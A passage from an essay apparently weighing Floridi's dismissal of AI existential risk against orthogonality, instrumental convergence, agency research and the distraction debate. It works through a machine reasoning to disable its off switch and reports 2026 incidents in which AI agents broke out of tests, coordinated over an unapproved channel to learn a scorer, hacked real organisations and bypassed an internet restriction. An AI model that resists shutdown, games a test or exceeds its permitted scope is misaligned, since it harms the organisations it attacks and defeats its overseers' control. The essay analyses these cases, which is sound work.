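That same month, *As the AI Bubble Deflates* (Duarte, 2024) pointed to falling share prices and disappointing adoption as signs that the bubble was already deflating. Two years later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A higher valuation doesn't refute Floridi, since prices rise in a bubble until it bursts. Revenue is better evidence. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, and in September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. If that figure is correct, the valuation OpenAI was seeking is about 20 times its revenue, compared with about 17 times in 2024, so its price has risen roughly in line with sales. But sales are not profits, and AI companies must eventually earn back what they are spending on data centres.

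Adoption has been slower, as Floridi expected. He pointed out that factories took about thirty years after the first power stations to adopt electricity widely. The share of American firms reporting AI use in response to the same US Census question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. These figures support Floridi's claim that AI would spread gradually, but they do not show whether investors have paid too much for it.

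A crash would not show that the technology had reached its limits either. Nerlich (2025) recalls that observers have distinguished a bubble in AI markets from one in AI technology, and that the internet survived the dot-com crash. Basco (2025), in *There is an artificial intelligence bubble*, notes that the recession after that crash was fairly mild, while the one after the property bubbles of the 2000s was catastrophic.

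A crash could still slow progress, because better algorithms have historically depended on ever more computing power, which costs money. The growth curve would then look just like Floridi's sigmoid, but the cause would be a lack of funding, and growth could resume once investors returned, as it did after the earlier AI winters.

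## Whether danger requires understanding

Floridi would not expect AI systems to threaten humanity even if they kept getting more capable. In his 2022 article, he says that a program that beats the world's best Go player differs from a person as a dishwasher does from somebody washing up by hand. He concludes from this that "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded".

### The missing premise

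Floridi makes this inference in a couple of sentences. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Present and foreseeable machines have no intelligence, understanding or consciousness.
2. Only something with intelligence, understanding or consciousness could threaten humanity.
3. So present and foreseeable machines can't threaten humanity.
4. So people can disregard any apocalyptic vision of AI.

Floridi asserts the first step and the last, but he never states the second, and the third doesn't follow without it.

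Taken literally, the second step is false, because smallpox and the asteroid that probably killed off the dinosaurs were deadly without understanding anything. Floridi can't consistently accept it, since in the same article he calls climate change "our biggest existential threat", and the climate has no intelligence. In 2023 he also granted that doing things with zero intelligence is "sometimes very painful".

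The premise is more plausible if it covers only opponents, which adapt when people resist them, and leaves out hazards such as asteroids, which don't. The machine that Bostrom fears would keep pursuing its aim and adjust its plans when people tried to stop it, and Floridi might say that only something with understanding could do that. But a chess program adjusts to every move by an opponent who is trying to beat it, and on Floridi's account it does so with no intelligence at all. If machines can defeat determined opponents at chess without understanding anything, what matters is how many other activities they can do this in, which is a question about their abilities.

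Floridi also lists "flexible intelligence", along with consciousness, emotions and self-awareness, among the things today's technologies work without. Flexible intelligence is a better candidate for what a dangerous machine would need, since people could easily contain a machine that did only one thing. But flexibility can be judged from behaviour, so if Floridi relied on it, his argument would depend on how well machines handle unfamiliar tasks, not on whether they understand them. Machines have improved a great deal at such tasks since 2022.

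Other writers have stated the missing premise. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites an article by R. K. Logan whose title calls consciousness "an essential condition for the singularity". One of Floridi's fiercest critics seems to accept the premise too, in the 2016 Next Web column that described the fear of Hawking and Musk as a fear of unknown developments that could produce "a self-conscious machine". Floridi can easily answer that fear, because nobody knows how to build such a machine.

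Researchers who study existential risk make a different case, but they don't seem to have answered Floridi directly. Readers have to reconstruct a reply from the researchers' general writing on the danger.

### Goals and the means to them

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers any intellect that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work that matters to them. Bostrom deliberately takes no position on whether such an intellect would have experiences. In a note he disagrees with Searle about whether a machine's thoughts could really be about anything, but calls the question irrelevant to his book. Russell's definition of intelligence doesn't require experience or understanding either. Roughly, a thing is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants,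 given what it has perceived.

"Wants" may sound like a word for creatures with minds, but the mathematics behind it doesn't require one. It comes from decision theory:

expected utility of an action = sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

In Russell's standard picture of AI, the designers give the machine utilities, which are numbers that rank outcomes. The machine estimates how probable each outcome is and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A more intelligent machine estimates better and searches through more actions, but neither changes the utilities. This is the simplest reason to believe Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can serve almost any goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* connects the thesis with David Hume, who argued that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. If the thesis is right, a machine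 won't acquire good goals merely by getting smarter, so its designers have to provide them.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish strong and weak versions of the orthogonality thesis. Under the strong version, every level of intelligence is compatible with every goal in every environment. Under the weak version, each combination is possible in at least one environment. They claim to have counterexamples to the strong version.

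The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes such a case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He starts from a well-known thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A stronger machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures it and demands that it adopt that goal instead. If the paperclip machine agrees, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The paperclip machine gives up its original goal because doing so will result in the most paperclips.

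The weak version of the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending this modest claim and then relying on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown. The complaint is fair when someone presents orthogonality as the whole argument. A superintelligence that only wants to count blades of grass may be possible, but that doesn't tell us how often training would produce one. Philosophers have also defended stronger claims. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that people will manage to align very powerful AI, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones.

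*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects any separation of intelligence from values and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is plausible about animals, but engineers train machines differently and for other purposes. Even if intelligence always came with values, they might not be kind ones, since evolution produced the needs of tapeworms as well as those of people. Evolution most reliably favours the needs for survival and resources, and these same needs make Bostrom's machine dangerous.

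Bostrom gets from odd goals to dangerous behaviour through instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals make many of the same means useful. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a machine's task is to fetch coffee, that success has utility V, and that the machine will succeed with probability p if nobody interferes. There is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. It can disable the switch first, but the delay would reduce its chance of success by 1%. Its expected utilities are then:

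- If it leaves the switch alone: 0.95 × p × V
- If it disables the switch: 0.99 × p × V

Disabling the switch is better for any p and V above zero, so the machine would do it even if its task were to count blades of grass or make paperclips. This is the point of Russell's remark that a machine "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". The machine doesn't need a built-in survival instinct or any fear. The same reasoning applies to acquiring electricity, money and computing power, which raise the chance of success at most tasks.

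The result depends on assumptions that designers can sometimes change. If tampering with the switch carried a penalty of more than 4% of p × V, the machine would leave it alone. If the task took two seconds, nobody would have time to interfere, so the machine would gain little by disabling the switch. A machine also can't disable a switch if none of its available actions affect it. A chess program chooses only among chess moves, so it doesn't defend its power supply, however well it plays.

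### Two senses of intelligence

The limits of the chess program are central to the best-known philosophical objection to this case. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument for existential risk as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

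Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. In the first, superintelligence is human intelligence and more of it, which they call general intelligence, while in the second it is only instrumental intelligence. If the meaning shifts in this way, the argument is invalid.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks false. People can reflect on their goals, and someone raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. An intellect that far exceeded ours should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person but threatens nobody, because it processes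 nothing outside the game. To become a threat, it would have to step outside the "frame" of the game and realise, for example, that it needs electricity. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to do this has general intelligence, and they see no reason why it would not also ask whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk suppose that the program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. But they apparently also suppose that it could not realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this line between what the program could and could not realise arbitrary.

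Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, so both premises can use the word in the same sense. The Go program can consider every thought on the list, but it may not accept them all. More intelligence makes a machine less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, since that is false. "Killing all humans has negative utility" is also false if utility means the number of games won. If utility means human happiness, the program can accept the statement as true without being motivated by it.

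This seems right, and the line is less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon think. The thoughts they expect the program to have are mostly about what would help it win. One thought they say it can't have is that stabbing a human hurts them and should therefore be avoided. The program could learn that stabbing hurts, as it learns other facts, and use this to predict how people will behave. Whether it avoids stabbing people depends on its goals. Similarly, confidence tricksters are often good at working out what other people feel, and use this to cheat them.

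Another of Müller and Cannon's illustrations supports Häggström. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who finds good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to the general of an army, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war, but she has not asked whether the war is worth winning. She takes a much wider view than the soldier but still serves a fixed final goal, which is all Bostrom's argument requires.

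Häggström also explains why a machine would rarely change its final goal. It would judge any other goal by its present one. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would choose whichever policy led to more paperclips. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond this goal, Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never really been to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. He later admits that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable final goal.

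The imaginary machine's single goal also helps Häggström's case. People have many goals, so they can criticise one in light of the others. Language models, like people, have no explicit list of utilities. Training gives them tendencies that may conflict, and nobody can yet tell by examining a model what it would do if it thought about them for long. Häggström shows that the argument for existential risk doesn't need two senses of intelligence, but not that the systems companies are now building would behave like the paperclip maximiser.

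He takes seriously one way the argument could fail. There might be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent might be able to discover them, and knowing them might compel it to act on them. If all three claims were true, a superintelligence would give up making paperclips for something better. Philosophers dispute each claim, and humanity might not be safe even if all three were true. Bostrom points out that if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have reason to convert all available matter, including inefficient human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

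Häggström doubts that there is a moral truth that would both bind machines and spare humanity, but he thinks the possibility should lower the estimated risk somewhat. For example, someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, and who gives such a truth a 30% chance of existing, should lower the estimate to 7%. His own estimate for the next hundred years is about 10%.

Müller and Cannon offer Floridi little support. They hope that a very intelligent machine would understand enough about ethics to reconsider its goals. If Floridi is right that machines understand nothing, no machine will do this, and people will have to deal with systems that are good at finding ways to achieve whatever goals they have. Müller and Cannon conclude that highly capable AI of this kind could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They agree with Bostrom that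 a machine could be this dangerous without understanding anything, though they don't attribute the danger to superintelligence.

### Danger from agency and power

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, calls an intelligence explosion "biologically implausible" and argues that agency is a nearer threat than intelligence. Like Barandiaran and Almendros, he uses living things as his model. A bacterium captures energy and reproduces, which a virus outside a cell cannot do. Hossaini traces hostility, docility and independence to an organism's first priority, staying alive.

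Evolution produced agents long before it produced intelligence. Slime moulds can solve a hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light, and bees can do numerical tasks by flying past the targets in a particular way, apparently without a concept of number. In 1998 researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, partly because its vision and movement were so limited. Hossaini thinks that if such a machine could also produce its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels and cause widespread harm without intelligence. He writes that "dumb bacteria kill more people than smart bombs". He wants engineering standards that forbid machines from drawing energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits that look for signs of agency on the internet.

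Hossaini's examples are good evidence against the premise missing from Floridi's argument, but weaker evidence that present AI is dangerous. No robot builds its own replacements from what it finds around it, and a language model depends on data centres that people supply, power and repair. But Hossaini is too quick to assume that a machine must have survival as its primary aim to act dangerously. In the coffee example, a goal that came entirely from outside was enough to give the machine a reason to disable its off switch.

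In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) explain how ordinary software agents can create risks of their own. They treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how well a system represents its surroundings, plans, learns from mistakes and works without supervision. A robotic vacuum cleaner scores low on most of them. People give a system more agency because they can't specify every step in advance. This makes the system more useful but reduces human control. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, names only the destination, and the car may have to brake before anyone could give it permission.

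Chai and Railton also think that agency and intelligence develop together. An agent acts on an expectation, compares it with what happens and corrects itself, so acting is a way of learning. Their examples include AlphaZero, which taught itself chess. If this is true more widely, Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence may not hold, because agents that learn from what they do will acquire the flexible problem-solving that Chai and Railton call intelligence. This problem-solving needn't involve understanding in Floridi's sense, but it would make the agents harder to control.

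Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a similar profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. He suggests, more speculatively, that the profile may help show when AI systems would seek power. It is more useful than asking whether a system is an agent, because a chatbot that only answers questions may plan quite well but have few direct effects, while a trading program may have large effects but hardly plan at all. One would expect power-seeking mainly in systems that score high on several dimensions.

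*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) introduces "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a range of similar environments that contain other agents. On this account, an AI is dangerous if it has a lot of this capacity and its relations with other agents may give it an incentive to harm them. These relations include competition, dependence and complementarity, in which each side has something the other can use. For example, a system that controlled a country's electricity would have great influence even if it couldn't write a sonnet. As long as it depended on people to maintain the power stations, it would have a reason to keep them alive and well. If robots took over the maintenance, it would lose that reason, even if it were no more intelligent than before.

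The danger can therefore change while the machine stays the same. Floridi could welcome this, since people decide what to connect a machine to and what to let it control. But it further weakens his inference from "no intelligence" to "no apocalypse".

### Humanity at large

Floridi thinks the serious risk is that people will misuse, overuse or underuse their technologies, to the detriment of the planet and much of humanity. He writes that "we are and shall remain, for any foreseeable future, the problem". He calls the problem with AI H.A.L., for "humanity at large", in contrast to HAL, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

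Floridi's clearest example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew after 16 hours. It was supposed to get smarter by talking to people, but users' messages soon had it praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. Floridi compares it to a paper towel that absorbed whatever people poured on it. This was misuse by the users, and arguably carelessness by Microsoft. He gives no such detailed examples of overuse and underuse, but letting a program decide who goes to prison might be overuse, and a hospital that refused to use a proven scanning tool would be underusing it.

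In Simeone's reading, Bostrom fears unchecked technology while Floridi fears unchecked human failings. This contrast describes the two writers' tone better than their arguments, because people also cause the disaster in Bostrom's scenarios, by building a powerful machine before they know how to give it the right goal. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Midas was to blame for the wish, but he still starved because his food turned to gold too.

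"Humans are the problem" can mean that people are responsible for what machines do. Bostrom and Russell could agree, because they write for the people who build machines and want those people to build them differently. The phrase can also mean that machines do harm only when people use them badly, so that better behaviour by users would be enough to prevent the harm. This second claim conflicts with Bostrom and Russell's position, and it fits poorly with Floridi and Sanders's view that an artificial agent can itself be a source of evil.

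Misuse, overuse and underuse are all things that users do. None of them quite covers a case in which nobody wanted or asked for the harmful result, and the machine took steps towards it that its makers had not foreseen. Several such cases became public in 2026.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills, and moved to contain them. METR, which OpenAI let investigate, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded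 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, according to Anadolu Agency. Three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said the tests had been misconfigured. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

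Floridi could read all this as confirmation, because people trained the agents to hack, told them to do it, and failed to seal off the tests. That description fits Anthropic's cases best. If a test is meant to contain only practice targets, and a mistake lets an agent reach real ones, the agent may be doing more or less what it was told to do when it attacks them. On this reading, the fault lies with whoever set up the test. The remedy is better engineering and stricter rules for the companies, and neither requires a theory about what machines want.

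The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain in this way. A faulty barrier explains how the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them worked together on something that wasn't their task. Bostrom could explain this by saying that knowing how the scorer works is useful for getting a good score, whatever the test is about, just as disabling the switch was useful for fetching coffee. The agents only had to be good at finding means to a high score and free enough to use them, so OpenAI did not have to give them a wish to break into Hugging Face. On this reading, they acted beyond their instructions but served an aim their makers had given them.

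The two readings are compatible, since people left the barrier weak and agents took an unwanted route through it, but they differ on what would prevent the next case. If misconfiguration is the whole explanation, agents are safe in a properly sealed test, and also at work if their permissions are well chosen. If agents also tend to overstep their limits when it helps them, they might exploit any permission, and companies need some way to change that tendency.

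Tests that were set up correctly have produced evidence of such a tendency, but it is inconsistent. The UK's AI Security Institute tried an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of whether models go beyond their permitted target, Sol did worse. The tests were different, so both results may be correct, but together they show that a model's restraint in one situation is a poor guide to its restraint in another. OpenAI later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed, had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests.

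Floridi could say that the agents did all this without understanding any of it, and nothing in these reports would refute him. When METR writes that understanding the scorer was the motive, it describes what the agents' actions were directed at, which doesn't settle whether they had desires in any deeper sense. But whether the agents understood or desired anything made no difference to the organisations whose systems they entered. If the agents understood nothing, then machines without understanding caused unintended harm, which is direct evidence against the idea that such machines are harmful only when people misuse them.

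The known intrusions are not evidence of a danger of extinction. They affected a small number of organisations, and people were able to find them and respond. Agents seeking a better score had no evident reason to hurt anybody, and they ran on computers that their makers could switch off. They were also working in software, the environment that suits them best, during tests that encouraged them to attack things. Ending humanity would require far greater abilities, such as surviving a worldwide effort to shut them down and causing vast physical destruction.

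The incidents support one step of Bostrom's argument, that capable agents will take harmful actions nobody requested because these are useful for a goal. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents will become powerful enough for this to threaten everyone. People who think extinction by AI likely and people who think it very unlikely could both have expected break-ins like these in 2026, so neither group has much reason to change its estimate. They would have more reason if an agent kept itself running for months after its makers had tried to stop it, on computers it had paid for or stolen, whether or not it understood what it was doing.

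## Existential risk as a distraction from present harms

Floridi thinks that fear of superintelligence is harmful regardless of whether machines ever cause harm. In his 2022 article, he writes that he used to find singularitarianism merely funny, like people in tinfoil hats, but now finds it "irresponsibly distracting". He calls it a preoccupation of the rich world and considers it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while billions of people lack basic necessities. He cites UNICEF and World Health Organization figures for 2019, when 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water, 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation and 3 billion lacked basic handwashing facilities.

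His charge contains four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The fear takes attention from present harms | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms, or the press and officials neglect them |
| It takes money and policy effort | Donors, researchers and legislators would otherwise have worked on present harms |
| It is a rich-world preoccupation | The danger matters less to poor people, or worrying about it makes rich societies do less for them |
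| It serves those who sell AI | The fear brings AI companies money or influence, and they spread it for that reason |

All four claims concern the effects of fearing superintelligence, not whether the fear is justified, so superintelligence could still be dangerous even if all four were true.

### Floridi's five tasks

Floridi ends the article with five tasks that he thinks deserve the attention instead, and calls them "all equally important":

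- Environment: AI should be environmentally friendly, and people should use it against disasters, disease, war and poverty.
- Human dignity: AI should treat people as ends and never as mere means, a principle Floridi takes from Kant.
- Shared benefits: AI will disrupt, eliminate and create millions of jobs, so everyone should share the gains and society should bear the costs.
- Autonomy: companies and governments that use AI to predict or influence behaviour, whether to sell things or to fight crime, should not undermine people's freedom.
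- Human flourishing: AI should "make us more human", which Floridi explains only by repeating his warning about misuse, overuse and underuse.

The environmental task is the easiest to measure. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. AI data centres can draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state at peak demand. Answering a year's questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o may use more water than 12 million people need for drinking. These figures make the environmental task look more urgent than it did in 2022, though most people without safe water lack it because nobody has built the pipes and treatment works, not because of data centres.

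The list is less helpful for setting priorities, which is what the charge of distraction is about. If all five tasks are equally important, a government with a limited budget can't tell from the list which to pay for first. Floridi also says we need "the smartest technologies we can build" to deal with the world's real evils. Anyone who wants such technologies has a reason to care whether people can control them, but Floridi doesn't mention control in any of the five tasks.

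### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

The claim about attention is the only one of the four that researchers have tested in a large experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online surveys with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

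Each survey had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

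The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would probably have looked true by chance.

| Rating | Survey | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
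| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
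| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines about extinction had distracted people, their ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one of the seven ratings fell: in May, participants who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the larger June survey did not reproduce it. June participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

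The title of the article is a little stronger than its findings. Hoes and Gilardi report in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which doesn't rule out a small effect. Their participants read five headlines and answered immediately, so the experiment can't show what years of such headlines would do. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas an editor with space for one story has to choose. If newspapers print stories about extinction instead of stories about biased software, readers may never hear of the bias, and no experiment on readers alone would detect this.

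Both sides have overinterpreted the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online post sympathetic to concern about existential risk, says it shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly treats the experiment as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, while leaving open whether talk of extinction affects funding, the choice of experts and what regulators attend to. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

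Another version of the claim is about climate change. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, grant that superintelligence is possible but worry that people find it too exciting to assess rationally. They extend the sociologist Max Weber's concept of charisma from leaders to threats, with Skynet, the hostile AI of the Terminator films, as their main example. They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's theory that people have a "finite pool of worry", and argue that worrying about Skynet leaves less for climate change, which has no villain.

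The ratings that Hoes and Gilardi report are all about AI, so they don't test this version directly. But if people had a fixed amount of worry, we would expect a new fear about AI to displace older fears about AI first, and it did not. Extinction also probably doesn't hold the public's attention so well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, the threat of extinction may hold people's attention much less in politics than at the cinema.

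### Money and the rich world

Existential-risk research would have to be very expensive to account for much of the money spent on AI. If rich societies are neglecting the poor to fund work related to AI, most of that money is going to AI itself. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related investment worldwide will be about $1 trillion in 2026. If existential-risk research cost $1 billion a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, it would equal a thousandth of that total. Divided among the 2.2 billion people without safely managed water, the $1 billion would come to about 45 cents each, and the $1 trillion to about $450 each.

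A small share of the total doesn't fully answer Floridi, though, because a charity that pays for research on superintelligence might otherwise have given the money to villages without wells, even if companies that build data centres would not have. Researchers' time matters too. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the argument that a focus on improbable disasters diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mostly on marginalised communities. It does not decide whether the argument is right, but suggests that the disagreement helps to keep AI safety and AI ethics researchers apart.

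*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funds and that Google searches for the topic had held steady or grown. This is some evidence against the idea that concern about existential risk has drawn attention and funding away from present harms, but it can't show how much funding those organisations would have received without the concern about extinction.

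Floridi's phrase "rich-world preoccupation" is also a claim about who worries. He may well be right, though we can't tell from the British and American surveys. But a danger to everyone is not a concern only for the rich just because rich people study it. Much of the research on climate change also comes from wealthy countries, and Floridi calls climate change our biggest existential threat. People in poor countries would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, and might have less protection against a partial one.

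In an interview after ChatGPT appeared, Floridi called the lack of clean water, which he said affects 800 million people, an existential risk. That isn't the usual sense of the term, but his moral point doesn't depend on it. These people are suffering now and there are known ways to help them, whereas nobody is sure that superintelligence will come or that present research would make it safer. This is a good argument for spending more on clean water, but it doesn't explain why the money should come from work on existential risk rather than from anything else rich societies buy.

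### Laws on both kinds of harm

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would be a distraction.

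They find the causal claims weakest. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Executives were prominent in debates on regulation long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and tobacco and energy executives usually played down risks. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024, Google took its image generator offline because of inaccurate and biased pictures, which its chief executive called "unacceptable".

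One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The authors concede that some distraction is possible. A regulator who thinks bias is the main danger may want companies to clean their training data, while one who fears a loss of control may consider that useless.

More recent figures partly support the complaint about executives. Stanford HAI reports that industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, while the academic share fell to 15%. Talk of extinction may not be the reason, because an industry that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars would send more witnesses anyway.

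Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) believe that fear of existential risk has already shaped policy. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in 2023, and that a Californian bill of 2024 would have required safety tests for the largest models. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and signed several others on deepfakes the same year. They also say that Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, and technology investors' ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's vow never to "stifle" AI, which the Associated Press reported in September 2026, and with the voluntary accord that he and six technology companies signed that month.

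The laws of 2025 and 2026 show no simple exchange of one kind of harm for the other:

- New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that a state commission was meanwhile examining AI's effects on workers.
- The European Union amended its AI rules in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, but postponed companies' duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.
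- Britain hosted the 2023 summit that emphasised existential risk, yet its government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A parliamentary committee called that month for a comprehensive bill to protect human rights.

The European delay weakened protection against present harms, because the postponed rules for high-risk systems cover software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. But the same package strengthened protection against other present harms, and neither change replaced existing rules with rules about extinction. Britain gave existential risk more prominence than almost any other country did, yet it still has no law devoted to that risk. Legislators have limited time, so attention to existential risk must take some away from present harms, but business pressure to postpone or weaken rules seems at least as likely to leave those harms unregulated.

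### Who gains from the fear

Floridi has criticized the companies more sharply since 2022. He said in the interview that earlier Singularitarians were at least sincere, but he called people who now spread alarm about AI while profiting from it hypocrites. His example was Musk, who signed the open letter asking for a pause and soon afterwards began buying technology for his own AI company.

Talk of existential risk could attract investors to the companies, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Warning about the risk also makes the companies look responsible, as Thorstad argued in a blog post that Swoboda and colleagues discuss. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a related charge and told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, points out that the subject had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

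In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work because of the risks they warn about, even though a few months matter in the race between AI companies. We would not expect this if the warnings were only advertising. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access, and the company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

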